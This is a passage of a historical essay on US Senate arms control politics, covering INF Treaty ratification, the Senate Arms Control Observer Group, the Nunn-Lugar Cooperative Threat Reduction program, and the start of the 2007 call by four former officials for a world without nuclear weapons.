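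A hawk could easily defend these terms because the Soviets would give up twice as many missiles as the Americans, with inspectors watching. When hearings began in early 1988, Time reported that no more than a dozen senators opposed the treaty, and that even hard-line conservatives did not think they could defeat it outright. Their best hope was a "killer" amendment that could force the two governments to renegotiate.

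Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, led the opposition. He objected that the treaty left the warheads intact, so the Soviets might mount them on other missiles aimed at the United States. Administration witnesses replied that the United States itself had insisted on keeping the warheads, to guard against a shortage of nuclear material and to hide sensitive technology from Soviet inspectors.

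Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified that the chiefs considered the treaty "militarily sufficient and adequately verifiable" and that it did not affect NATO's basic strategy. This weakened the case of Senator Larry Pressler, a South Dakota Republican who wanted equal conventional forces in Europe before the Senate approved the treaty. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a prominent conservative who had been Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, had doubts about parts of the treaty, but she warned that failing to go ahead would deepen European fears that the United States had become ungovernable.

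Democrats also wanted the treaty, but 1988 was an election year and they did not want Republicans to take all the credit. According to the delegation member's memoir, they argued that the text was flawed and needed their help. Nunn, by then chairman of Armed Services, said that problems in the wording, including a double negative, might let the Soviets keep producing a key part of the SS-20, their main missile of this type. The negotiators disagreed but eventually returned to Geneva and fixed the point with the help of "puzzled but intensely irritated" Soviets, which won Nunn's vote.

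The memoir treats this largely as partisan maneuvering, but the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* reported that the Senate had found flaws the administration had missed. Final debate was delayed for several days while Shultz met the Soviet foreign minister to resolve questions from the Armed Services and Intelligence committees. Nunn had been co-chairman of the observers when the talks began, but he still had objections to the wording after the signing.

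### Who decides what a treaty means

A larger dispute concerned the ABM Treaty of 1972. The Reagan administration wanted to test space-based missile defenses, which the treaty did not allow as senators had understood it in 1972. The administration claimed that the secret negotiating record supported a looser reading. Critics called this the Sofaer doctrine, after the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer. Nunn's analysis ran to 24 pages of the Congressional Record in May 1987, going by the page numbers in govinfo's *Arms Control* index.

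Senators who vouched for a treaty had reason to worry about the administration's claim, because they needed to know that a president would not later reinterpret the treaty based on papers they had never seen.

During the INF hearings, Joseph Biden of Delaware had Shultz present a detailed history of the negotiations. Nunn went further and invited Moscow to object to anything the administration told the Senate, saying he would take silence as agreement. The Senate also demanded the entire INF negotiating record, though the delegation member doubted that any senator ever read it.

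Democrats on the Foreign Relations Committee then added the "Biden condition" to the resolution of ratification. Byrd, who had become majority leader in 1987, rewrote it on the floor. His version bound the president to the "common understanding" he and the Senate shared when the Senate gave its consent (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*). In a 1997 debate preserved at govinfo, Biden said he was proud to see his name on the condition but had spent seven months in the hospital after suggesting it.

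Twenty Republicans supported the provision. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, called it unconstitutional and tried twice to soften it, losing by 67 to 30 and 64 to 33. In a statement (Reagan Library, 1988), Reagan welcomed the Senate's approval of the treaty and thanked both leaders, but repeated his constitutional concerns. Nixon and Carter had offered hawks more weapons and bigger budgets in exchange for supporting their treaties. Reagan, a hawk himself, had to accept the provision's limits on presidential power to get his treaty past the Democrats quickly.

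### The vote of May 1988

Conservatives tried ten times to amend the treaty's text and failed each time, never winning more than 26 votes. Helms argued that the treaty was invalid because Gorbachev was an official of the Communist Party and not of the Soviet government. The Senate voted 91 to 6 for Pell's motion to set that objection aside, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 565*. Steve Symms of Idaho wanted to delay the treaty until the president certified that the Soviets were complying with the unratified SALT II. Two days after the vote on Helms's objection, Lugar got the Senate to set Symms's proposal aside by 89 to 8, according to Voteview.

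Wallop, one of the original observers, offered an amendment to stop either country from producing missile stages that resembled or could replace those of a banned missile. The Senate voted 68 to 26 to kill it, again on a motion from Pell, according to Voteview. So members of the group were managing the treaty's defense while another member tried to change it. On May 25, Helms told reporters, "I would admit that I am licked."

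Democrats pushed for a vote before Reagan was due to meet Gorbachev in Moscow at the end of the month, while some conservative Republicans were content to let the debate run on. On May 27, the Senate approved the treaty by 93 to 5. Supporters had expected perhaps ten votes against. The five opponents were the Republicans Helms, Symms, Wallop and Gordon Humphrey of New Hampshire, and one Democrat, Ernest Hollings of South Carolina.

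### Did the observers make a difference?

The Federation of American Scientists concedes that the group's influence is hard to show, because both parties saw arms control as vital in the group's most active years. The Federation also says that every original member voted for the INF Treaty, but Wallop, one of the ten founders it lists, voted against it. Of the ninety other senators, four voted no. These numbers are too small to show that observing the talks made senators less favorable to the treaty, and they are no evidence that it made them more favorable.

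Other evidence suggests that the treaty would have passed without the group. Opponents were few when the hearings began, and the House endorsed the treaty in a symbolic vote of 393 to 7 that April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). Nixon's ABM Treaty had passed almost unanimously before the Observer Group existed.

Reagan's reputation is a stronger explanation. He had fought communist influence in Hollywood, attacked President Ford's policy toward Moscow from the right in 1976, and used his first press conference as president to call détente a "one-way street." *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025), by the political scientist Michael Goldfien, cites the historian Melvyn Leffler's judgment that Reagan's reputation for toughness gave him flexibility with the Soviets that other American politicians lacked. Public approval of Carter's Soviet policy had fallen as he sought cooperation,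 whereas approval of Reagan's rose sharply when he began to engage with Moscow more actively.

The polls cannot separate the effect of Reagan's reputation from that of Gorbachev's behavior, though. Brezhnev's government had invaded Afghanistan while SALT II was before the Senate. Gorbachev accepted inspections and called for the abolition of nuclear weapons by 2000, and in late 1987, 60% of Americans agreed that he was different from earlier Soviet leaders. A dovish president might also have found it easier to win support for a treaty with Gorbachev than with Brezhnev. Goldfien argues that each leader's reputation helped the other, and Gorbachev seems to have agreed that Reagan's helped. Nixon had urged Gorbachev in July 1986 to deal with Reagan rather than wait for a more dovish successor. After Reagan's death, Gorbachev wrote that Reagan's most important attribute was that he "had the trust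 of the American ..."

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a harder test of the group, because the Senate voted on it in 1997, under a Democratic president. The observers had also followed the convention's negotiations, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Thoughts on Strengthening Senate Oversight of Nuclear Arms Control* (2013), yet Senate Republicans split almost evenly. If years of briefings had built lasting trust across party lines, more of them should have voted for it.

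The group's contribution was probably more modest. Its members could answer colleagues' questions, and the negotiators learned early what might cause trouble in the Senate. That would matter most in a close vote, and the votes on the two big nuclear treaties that the group followed from the start were not close. The second treaty, START I, came out of the same Geneva talks. Wallop tried to amend it too, and lost again, according to the U.S. Senate's list of votes.

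### From Observer Group to National Security Working Group

In March 1999, the Senate replaced the Observer Group with a National Security Working Group, as proposed by Trent Lott of Mississippi, the Republican majority leader. According to a release from the U.S. Senate (1999), the twenty members would follow negotiations on missile defense and export controls as well as on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Lott said this would strengthen oversight. The Federation of American Scientists thinks he wanted to reduce the Senate's attention to arms control. It also says the change reflected the mood after the Senate defeated the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, but that vote didn't take place until October.

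The new members included supporters of arms control such as Lugar and Kennedy, but also Helms, who had led the fight against the INF Treaty, and Jon Kyl of Arizona, who served as a co-chairman. The group did little under George W. Bush, who pursued few binding arms agreements.

The group became active again in July 2009, when the Obama administration began briefing senators on the New START negotiations. About half of those invited attended its meetings, but only two senators went to observe the talks. Kyl was now the Republicans' main negotiator on the treaty. According to the Federation's history, which draws on an interview with a congressional staffer, he used the meetings to look for weaknesses in the treaty and attack it in front of his colleagues. Senate staff responded by opening the meetings to every member of the Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees. They also made sure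 that John Kerry or Carl Levin, two senior Democrats, was always there to answer him.

Levin still found the group useful because senators could raise concerns before the treaty was finished. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that Kyl's prominence had some value for the treaty's supporters. By bargaining with him over the nuclear stockpile, they could show other Republicans that they took its upkeep seriously. Only four of the thirteen Republicans who voted for New START belonged to the group, and of those four only Lugar was a strong advocate. The access that let Nunn find problems and then support the INF Treaty was just as useful to a senator who did not want an agreement.

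### Decline and proposals for revival

Lugar, the last of the original observers, left the Senate in January 2013. That March, Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, tried to abolish the group by cutting its $700,000 budget. The Senate defeated his amendment 53 to 44, according to *Strengthening Senate Oversight of Nuclear Security*, published by CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland.

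The same month, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation proposed a new Observer Group. It argued that the original had worked because senators felt negotiators took their concerns seriously. It also argued that a new group would have time to build support, since no treaty was awaiting a vote. It wanted party leaders to choose members who were serious about the process, but leaders who oppose a treaty have little reason to do so. When Dole helped found the original group in 1985, he was backing a president of his own party.

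In *Deep U.S.-Russia malaise calls for a liaison between Trump and Congress*, written during Donald Trump's first term, Nunn and Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, suggested that a liaison group of senior members from both houses work with the administration on Russia. They wrote of the original Observer Group that "It worked," but Nunn was one of its founders, and the treaties they credited to it had other advantages.

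The Working Group still exists. In 2025, party leaders appointed nine Republicans (Congressional Record, 2025) and nine Democrats (Congressional Record, *Appointments*, 2025). They include the chairmen and senior Democrats of both Armed Services and Foreign Relations, so the group has much the same kind of members as in 1985. But it has no negotiation to observe. New START has expired, leaving no binding limits on US or Russian long-range weapons, as Legis1 notes.

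Some legislators who want new limits now work through a separate Nuclear Weapons and Arms Control Working Group. Its co-chairs have included Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley and Representative Don Beyer, according to Foreign Policy for America's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*. All three are Democrats. When the co-chairs reintroduced a bill on nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia, ExchangeMonitor identified them by party in its headline, *Senate arms control Dems reintroduce bill on Saudi nuclear agreement* (2026).

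## The Nunn-Lugar Act and Cooperative Threat Reduction, 1991 to 2013

In late October 1991, Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, asked the Senate's arms control observers for American help. He told them that his country lacked the money and buildings to store and dismantle the nuclear weapons it had promised to give up. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013) reconstructs his visit and other events of that autumn from participants' memoirs and later studies.

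Congress could help him with an ordinary spending measure, which did not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. But it meant spending American money on a country that still had thousands of warheads able to reach the United States, in hard economic times and a year before a presidential election. A first attempt collapsed on November 13, but the Senate approved another on November 25 by 86 to 8. The resulting program, known as Nunn-Lugar and later as Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), paid to secure and destroy former Soviet weapons.

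### The plan that failed

That August, hard-line Soviet officials had detained President Mikhail Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to seize power, but their coup failed within days. Sam Nunn was at a conference in Budapest when a Russian friend urged him to come to Moscow at once. He went, met Gorbachev, and asked him whether he had kept control of the nuclear weapons during the coup. Gorbachev did not answer, according to *The Nunn-Lugar Vision*, a booklet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Nunn later founded.

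Nunn came home wanting to help the Soviets keep control of their weapons and convert arms factories to civilian work. Les Aspin, the Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, had separately proposed $1 billion in humanitarian aid about a week after the coup. Nunn and Aspin combined their ideas in a plan that offered up to $1 billion from the defense budget to provide humanitarian aid, move, store and dismantle weapons, convert factories, and clean up military sites. It would also have trained and housed officers leaving the Soviet missile forces.

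In early November, the two chairmen added the plan to the annual defense bill while a conference committee was reconciling the House and Senate versions. A week later, Nunn took it out. The Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon’s Bill* reported strong opposition from both parties. The opposition began with conservative Republicans, but Democratic leaders had been accusing President Bush of ignoring domestic needs, and Harris Wofford, a Pennsylvania Democrat, had just won a Senate seat in an upset by stressing those needs. Nunn and Aspin asked Bush for a statement of support. His administration repeated only that it had "no objection" to having the power to spend Pentagon money this way.

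Nunn's standing as a hawk did not save the plan. He had demanded a larger defense budget in exchange for supporting SALT II, and by 1991 few senators had more authority to say that a use of Pentagon money would make the country safer. By his account, senators from both parties told him that the step was necessary but that their constituents wanted them to "help the people of America for a change." A hawk can reassure colleagues who fear that a policy is dangerous, but Nunn had no special authority on whether voters would accept this one.

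### Twelve days in November

When Nunn withdrew the plan, he said he would try again early the next year, though he worried that election-year politics would kill it. He got another chance much sooner.

On November 19, David Hamburg brought three scholars to Capitol Hill to meet Nunn and Richard Lugar, the Indiana Republican. Hamburg was president of the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that had paid for research on avoiding nuclear war since the early 1980s. The scholars were William Perry of Stanford, John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution and Ashton Carter of Harvard.

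Ashton Carter had led a study, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, of what might happen to the nuclear arsenal if the Soviet Union broke up. Specialists who worried about accidental war had long focused mostly on missiles and warning systems. Carter explained 25 years later, in the Department of Defense's *Carter*, that people ran the system controlling the weapons, so it could not be immune if the society around it fell apart. His study recommended that the United States help any successor governments keep the weapons safe.

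Three Senate aides, Robert Bell, Kenneth Myers and Richard Combs, were already working on a similar scheme. Carter stayed after the meeting to draft a bill with them.

In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Ask an Expert* (2016), Lugar traced his own interest to a 1986 visit to Geneva with Nunn and other senators, which began years of meetings with Soviet officials. In 1991, some of those officials told him and Nunn that unpaid soldiers were deserting posts that guarded nuclear weapons, and might try to sell nuclear fuel to support their families. Lugar called this a significant motivation, though not the only one. The contacts senators made through the Observer Group may have mattered more here than in any treaty vote.

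Nunn and Lugar invited sixteen senators to breakfast on November 21, and Carter repeated his briefing. In a book that Soskis quotes, Carter and Perry recalled that the senators offered their support, though some had motives besides the danger. Carter had to promise Nunn that he would keep quiet about the horse trading. The terms of those trades are not known, so the usual explanation, that the briefing alone persuaded the senators, may be incomplete.

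The next day, Nunn and Lugar argued their case in the *Washington Post*. On November 25, they offered an amendment to a minor bill that let the Pentagon transfer surplus tanks and guns to NATO allies. The amendment, printed in the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), allowed the president to take up to $500 million from the defense budget to help destroy Soviet nuclear, chemical and other weapons, to move and store them safely until then, and to stop them from spreading.

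The eight senators who voted no were all Republicans. Two of them, Malcolm Wallop and Don Nickles, were original members of the Observer Group. The seven other original members still in the Senate voted yes. Later that day, senators voted 87 to 7 to let the president spend another $200 million on an airlift of food and medicine. The House agreed to the weapons program by voice vote. On December 12, two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist, Bush signed the law, which allowed up to $400 million for the program.

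### What changed between the two plans

Supporters repeatedly said the new plan was about weapons, whereas the old one had looked like foreign aid. Connie Mack, a Florida Republican, told the Senate that he and his colleagues had removed humanitarian aid and the retraining of Soviet soldiers and workers from the plan. Robert Byrd, who had voted against most foreign aid for years, wanted his constituents in West Virginia to know that this was not foreign aid. Nunn called it "self-defense" and compared it to an oil filter, a small expense now that would save the cost of a new engine.

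The airlift vote complicates this explanation. If senators had turned against the first plan mainly because it included food and medicine, they should have been more reluctant to vote for the airlift than for the weapons program, but the airlift got one more vote. David Boren, the Oklahoma Democrat who sponsored it, also presented it as a security measure. He argued that hunger that winter might bring down Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, and leave 30,000 warheads to leaders hostile to the United States. Together, the two amendments restored $700 million of the original $1 billion. The parts they did not restore, such as housing for Soviet officers, were harder to describe as protection for Americans.

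Both plans drew on the defense budget, a point Nunn repeated on November 25 to answer senators who wanted the money spent at home. Under the new plan's stricter terms, the president did not have to spend anything and could not take money from accounts that the defense secretary considered essential to military readiness. At the request of Byrd, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, the sponsors also made the spending subject to the normal appropriations process. Byrd then offered his own amendment urging House and Senate negotiators to provide the money before Congress adjourned.

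Hawks and doves could support these terms for different reasons. Byrd and Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, hoped that a smaller Soviet arsenal would let the United States cut its own defense budget. Mack emphasized that the money would eliminate weapons aimed at Americans. Hawks had demanded a promise of new American weapons in 1963 and 1972, but this law gave skeptics conditions on the Soviets instead.

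Some of the messengers were new. Nunn had sponsored both plans, but Lugar, a former chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, joined him on the second. Lugar was not obviously more hawkish than Nunn, but he was a Republican and helped bring in other Republicans. Bob Dole, the Republican leader, cosponsored the amendment, as did Jesse Helms, who had led the fight against the INF Treaty three years earlier. According to Nunn, Helms suggested the condition that recipients let Americans verify the destruction of the weapons. Helms missed the vote, but conservatives worried about looking soft on Moscow could point to his name on the amendment.

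The parties also agreed to stop attacking each other over the issue. Dole complained that Bush was "getting a little tender from being beaten up" for helping people overseas. He said it would be unfair to criticize the president for spending money that the Senate had voted for. Albert Gore, a Tennessee Democrat, agreed that Bush should not have to fear partisan criticism over this measure. Two weeks earlier, senators had worried that their votes would be used against them. If nearly all of them voted yes, none could easily attack another for it.

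Bush did little to bring this about. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid* (1991) reported that the White House supported the new version. But during the debate Dole and Ted Stevens, both Republicans, said they did not know the White House's position, and Nunn said only that officials were not opposed. He predicted that they would support it if the vote was large.

The truce between the parties best explains, of all these changes, why the food and weapons measures both passed by huge margins. But Lugar's sponsorship and the breakfast briefing helped produce the truce, so we cannot say how much senators would have changed their positions without them.

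### Foundations, senators and the Soviet collapse

Soskis asked how much credit philanthropy deserved. Carnegie had funded Carter's study and arranged the meeting where the senators heard about it. The MacArthur Foundation had given Brookings $5 million over five years, starting in 1989, for research that included cooperation with Moscow on controlling weapons. Congress rejected the first plan before senators heard Carter's briefing and accepted the idea afterward, which seems to offer a natural comparison. Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen Senate opinion change so abruptly.

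Much else changed in the same twelve days, which weakens the comparison. Soskis also writes that several senators who had voted against the first plan changed their votes. But Nunn had withdrawn that plan before it came to a vote, so there is no list of opponents to compare with the 86 senators who voted for the second.

Soskis was unsure how much of the study made its way into the law, but the Congressional Record partly settles this. Nunn told the Senate that the study's main conclusion was that the turmoil created three dangers: the weapons might end up under governments that could not keep them safe, someone might steal, sell or use them, or they might spread beyond Soviet territory. The amendment's opening findings list the same dangers in almost the same words. But Nunn and Aspin's first plan had already included money for transporting, storing and dismantling weapons. The study seems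 to have given the senators evidence and language for an idea Nunn already had.

In a thesis on the program, Newman argues that Congress was decisive in creating and shaping it. A Harvard colleague of Carter's came close to agreeing, telling the researcher Sara Kutchesfahani that Congress might have lacked the content for a law without the study, but that the scholars could never have turned their ideas into law without Nunn, Lugar and Aspin.

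Kutchesfahani gives more weight to Mikhailov and three other Soviet visitors, who conveyed the sense of crisis. The debate on November 25 suggests that different senators responded to different warnings. Stevens cited the Soviet scientists, who had made a "very, very compelling case." Boren cited American intelligence, and Nunn cited the Harvard study. Their remarks are better evidence than memoirs written years later. Carter and Perry, for example, wrongly remembered both the date of the vote, which they gave as November 28, and the bill, which they said was the annual defense bill.

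The collapse of Soviet power was necessary for the program, because a confident government in Moscow would hardly have asked Americans to help take apart its arsenal. But the collapse was already well under way on November 13, so the senators' bargaining better explains why one plan failed and the next succeeded. Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar law without the foundation-funded study, but almost certainly not as quickly. Nunn himself had expected to wait until 1992, which supports this conclusion. It is impossible to know whether a few months' delay would have led to the loss of a weapon.

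### Conditions and annual fights

Before the United States could spend any money on a country, the president had to certify that the country was committed to:

- investing substantial resources of its own in destroying the weapons
- forgoing military modernization beyond its legitimate defense needs, or to replace the weapons it destroyed
- not reusing material from destroyed warheads in new ones
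- helping the United States verify the destruction
- complying with relevant arms control agreements
- respecting human rights, including those of minorities

Joseph Biden thought the list of conditions was illogical. He believed the United States should take any chance to dismantle the Soviet arsenal, whatever Moscow did about human rights or other treaties. Wallop had the opposite worry, that the conditions were too vague, and asked who would decide what counted as a "substantial" investment. Lugar answered that the president would.

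The wording required presidents to certify only that a country was committed to meeting the conditions, not that it was actually meeting them. House Republicans later tried to require actual compliance by deleting the words "committed to" from a draft defense bill for 1996. The Clinton administration could not comfortably have certified that Russia was meeting all six conditions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda*, an account of the program's first six years.

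Nunn and Lugar soon brought back parts of the original plan. In March 1992, they took a trip to Russia and Ukraine, subsidized by Carnegie, with two other senators and with Carter, Perry and Hamburg. Afterward, they persuaded Congress to let the program pay for factory conversion, environmental cleanup and housing for former missile officers. These additions proved hard to defend after Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, and new House leaders described most or all of the program as foreign aid. By the end of 1995, Congress had stopped the program's money for a fund that invested in former arms factories, and had also turned against housing and cleanup.

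The program survived partly because the Clinton administration divided it. In 1995, it moved some projects from the Defense Department to the Energy and State departments, which did not face the same yearly certification. Coordination suffered, but funding for several of the projects increased.

Most of the remaining attacks came in the House. In 1996, Gerald Solomon, a New York Republican, proposed ten new conditions, including an end to Russian military activity in Chechnya and to intelligence sharing with Cuba. Cabinet members and outside groups lobbied against the proposal, and the House narrowly defeated it, 220 to 202.

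The next year, Solomon and Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, tried to block the money unless Russia cancelled a sale of anti-ship missiles to China. The House approved their proposal by 213 to 205. Ron Dellums, a liberal California Democrat who had become the senior Democrat on the defense committee, called for a second vote. He won over liberals who shared the Republicans' concern about Russian arms sales, while administration officials and another Democrat lobbied the Democratic defense hawks. The proposal then failed by 215 to 206.

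A letter from that fight shows how much the security label mattered. In it, Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican, and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged colleagues not to attach the missile-sale condition to threat reduction, though both had voted to attach it to a foreign aid bill. The sale and Russia's conduct were the same in both cases, but they considered threat reduction money part of America's own defense. Thornberry also had a local reason to know the subject well, since he was one of three Republican supporters whose districts contained nuclear laboratories or storage sites.

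The Senate supported CTR more than the House did. In 1997, Bob Smith of New Hampshire, one of the eight senators who had voted no in 1991, persuaded the Armed Services Committee to cut $60 million from CTR and $25 million from related work on securing nuclear material. Nunn had retired by then, but Lugar and three colleagues from both parties proposed restoring the money, and the Senate agreed by voice vote. The House had cut $97.5 million from a request of $382 million, and Senate negotiators made the House accept the full amount. Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican who cosponsored Lugar's proposal, told the Senate it was vital to the effort against proliferation, according to the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997).

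After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, Congress expanded the program at President George W. Bush's request. But Digges (2002), writing for the environmental group Bellona, reported that the program had stalled twice in 2002 while Congress debated whether to let the president waive the annual certification. In 2003, Congress allowed the program to operate outside the former Soviet Union, and the program later helped Albania destroy a newly discovered stock of chemical weapons.

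### What the money bought

The Pentagon told Congress it planned to spend $1.5 billion for fiscal years 1992 to 1996. According to GAO, Congress's auditing agency, 45% was for eliminating missiles, bombers and other delivery vehicles, and 28% was for controlling nuclear weapons and material. Another 15% was for demilitarization, which included factory conversion, and 5% was for chemical weapons.

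Lugar's office and NTI published regular scorecards of the results. The 1997 figures below come from the Arms Control Association, the 2009 figures from Soskis, and the rest from NTI.

| | April 1997 | December 2009 | October 2012 | Target for 2017 | Declared Soviet total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | about 4,500* | 7,514 | 7,610 | 9,265 | 13,300 |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | – | 768 | 902 | 1,041 | 1,473 |
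| Missile silos eliminated | 150 | 498 | 498 | 652 | 831 |
| Submarine missile launchers eliminated | 128 | – | 492 | 612 | 728 |
| Bombers eliminated | 35 | 155 | 155 | 155 | 233 |

*\* About 3,300 that Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent to Russia, and 1,200 that Russia took off its own missiles and other systems.*

A warhead could be counted as "deactivated" without Americans having watched it being taken apart, and Russian officials were reluctant to let them near that work. It is also unclear how many of these weapons Russia would have retired anyway. START I already required large cuts, and the Clinton administration claimed only that American help had sped up Russia's compliance by as much as two years.

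The program's clearest achievement was outside Russia. When the Soviet Union broke up, it left 3,429 strategic warheads in other republics, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2016). Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine could not afford to remove and destroy the weapons on their territory, and American aid gave them another reason not to keep the weapons. All the strategic warheads had gone to Russia by the end of 1996. Bernstein and Wood (2010), in *The Origins of Nunn-Lugar and Cooperative Threat Reduction*, describe the missile base at Pervomaysk in Ukraine, where hundreds of hydrogen bombs had been aimed at the United States. The program eliminated the missiles and their silos within a few years.

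In 1994, American officials also flew some 600 kilograms of poorly guarded highly enriched uranium, enough for dozens of bombs, out of Kazakhstan. By the end of 1996, nearly 19,000 former Soviet weapons scientists and technicians had taken part in civilian research funded by the United States and its partners. That number is harder to interpret because nobody knows how many would otherwise have sold their skills to another country.

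### The critics' case

Before the Senate voted for the program, Wallop made the most lasting argument against it. He said that money is fungible, so if Americans paid for a job the Soviets had promised to do, the Soviets could spend the savings on something else. In the mid-1990s, the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, applied this argument to Russia's military, claiming that the aid had eased its budget problems and freed money for the war in Chechnya and for modernizing its weapons. Cato also argued that the program had become a Pentagon bureaucracy that had accomplished very little, and it wanted Congress to end the funding.

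These complaints are hard to reconcile. Cato thought the lack of progress might be a blessing because the program had not had the chance to waste much money, but a program that had spent little could not have freed much Russian money for other uses.

Wallop's argument depends on whether Russia would have paid to dismantle its old missiles without the aid. If it would have left them in their silos, the aid freed no Russian money. Supporters thought this more likely because Russia was nearly broke, and the Arms Control Association doubted that Moscow would have spent much of its limited money on dismantlement. The association added that most specialists did not see Russia's new missiles as a violation of START I. Many thought them less threatening because they carried one warhead each and were replacing missiles that carried several.

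Much of the program's aid was equipment, such as cranes, plasma cutters and incinerators for rocket fuel, and work by American contractors. This made the aid harder to steal, but it does not answer Wallop's argument, because a government that receives a crane it would have bought anyway still saves the money. His argument is strongest for routine work that START I already required Russia to do, and weakest for the removal of warheads from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which could not have paid for it themselves.

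The auditors agreed with some of the narrower criticisms. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994) found that the Pentagon planned to commit 81% of the program's money to 36 projects, mostly for its main priorities. But GAO suggested that Congress consider withholding large sums from Russian factory conversion, whose prospects were uncertain. The following June, GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) proposed cutting about $34 million from a $104 million request for destroying Russian chemical weapons, and recorded that Congress had acted on the suggestion.

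Record keeping was also poor at first. The Pentagon had to report to Congress each year on what had happened to the aid. Its first report, dated January 5, 1995, did not come out until May 31, and GAO found its list of deliveries outdated and inaccurate. The full title of GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1997) says the reporting "has improved." Better records could show whether a crane had reached the right shipyard, but not how Russia used any money it saved.

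### Russia ends the old agreement

The work in Russia rested on an agreement that Presidents Bush and Yeltsin signed on June 17, 1992 (Budjeryn 2017, *Sen. Sam Nunn*). The agreement's last extension was due to expire in June 2013.

Lugar went to Moscow in the summer of 2012, a few months after losing his party's primary, to ask Russia to extend the program. He recalled that the foreign ministry was willing to look for a way to continue, but defense ministry officials wanted the Americans to "wrap things up and move on," and he sensed little appreciation for their joint work. Soviet officials had asked for help in 1991 because they could not pay for the work themselves. By 2012 Russia could, and its military had less reason to let Americans onto its bases.

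The agreement expired the following June with some of the work unfinished. NTI's scorecard from October 2012 shows 154 silos and 168 mobile missile launchers still to be eliminated to meet the 2017 targets. Some cooperation on securing nuclear material continued for a time under a narrower arrangement, and the Pentagon kept running the program in other countries.

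## Four former officials call for a world without nuclear weapons, 2007 to 2013

Sam Nunn spent much of the 1990s persuading Congress to pay for the destruction of former Soviet weapons. On January 4, 2007, ten years after he left the Senate, he and three former cabinet members published an article in the *Wall Street Journal* asking the United States to lead the world toward eliminating nuclear weapons. It was the first of five.

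George Shultz had been secretary of state when Reagan signed the INF Treaty. William Perry was one of the scholars who met Nunn and Lugar in 1991 to discuss the Soviet arsenal, and he later became President Clinton's defense secretary. Henry Kissinger had sold SALT I to conservative senators for Nixon and then served as secretary of state until 1977. Shultz and Kissinger were Republicans, and Perry and Nunn were Democrats.

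All four had spent years maintaining or defending the American arsenal, and Perry sometimes told his Stanford students that he had "helped create these deadly weapons." But none of them had fought arms agreements as Henry Jackson or Jesse Helms had.

### From Reykjavik to the *Wall Street Journal*

Max Kampelman, the conservative Democrat who had led Reagan's negotiators in Geneva, revived the idea of eliminating nuclear weapons. In October 1986 he was in Reykjavik, Iceland, where Reagan and Gorbachev nearly agreed to eliminate them all but failed because of a dispute over limits on Reagan's missile defense program. David Hoffman, a reporter at the summit, recalled that Kampelman was near tears. Hoffman tells the story in *Band of Brothers Against the Bomb*, his Arms Control Association review of the journalist Philip Taubman's 2012 book about the campaign.

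For the summit's twentieth anniversary, Shultz and the physicist Sidney Drell held a conference at Stanford University's Hoover Institution on October 11 and 12, 2006 (Drell and Shultz, *Implications of the Reykjavik summit on its twentieth anniversary*, 2007). In their preface to the proceedings, they explained that they wanted to discuss the summit's implications more than what had happened there.

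Kampelman had argued for abolition in the *New York Times* that April, and he read a short paper on it at the conference. Hoffman, who was in the audience, thought it "woefully idealistic." Shultz had avoided endorsing the idea. According to Taubman, he listened to Kampelman and then suddenly declared that he favored abolishing all nuclear weapons, something he had not said in public since Reykjavik.

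Shultz, Perry and Nunn later recruited Kissinger, who was the least convinced of the four. He told Taubman that he had signed out of respect for the others and "might not have gone all that distance had I done it by myself." The Los Angeles Times' *'The Partnership' review* adds that he told friends he doubted the plan could work. Readers in 2007 saw his signature but did not know about his doubts.

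Drell and sixteen other participants endorsed the article. They included Admiral William Crowe, who had testified for the INF Treaty as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Abraham Sofaer. Nunn had opposed Sofaer's reading of the ABM Treaty in the Senate.

### The argument and the eight steps

Shultz, Perry and colleagues (2007), in *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, considered deterrence essential during the Cold War but thought it was becoming "increasingly hazardous and decreasingly effective." Washington and Moscow had spent decades developing safeguards against accidents, misjudgments and unauthorized launches, and had survived their errors. New nuclear states would start without that experience, and more of them would mean more pairs of enemies who might miscalculate. North Korea had just tested a bomb and Iran was enriching uranium. The four were most alarmed by terrorists, who they thought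 could not be deterred.

The four also believed that a joint effort to eliminate nuclear weapons would strengthen the campaign to stop the North Korean and Iranian nuclear programs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons had agreed not to acquire them, and states with them had agreed to give them up over time. Many governments had come to doubt that the nuclear powers intended to keep their side of the agreement.

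They proposed eight steps:

- change the way nuclear forces are deployed so that leaders have more warning time
- substantially reduce the forces of every nuclear-armed state
- eliminate short-range weapons designed for deployment near an enemy
- work with senators of both parties to ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty
- secure all weapons and weapons-usable material to the highest standard
- control uranium enrichment, while guaranteeing fuel for power reactors at a reasonable price
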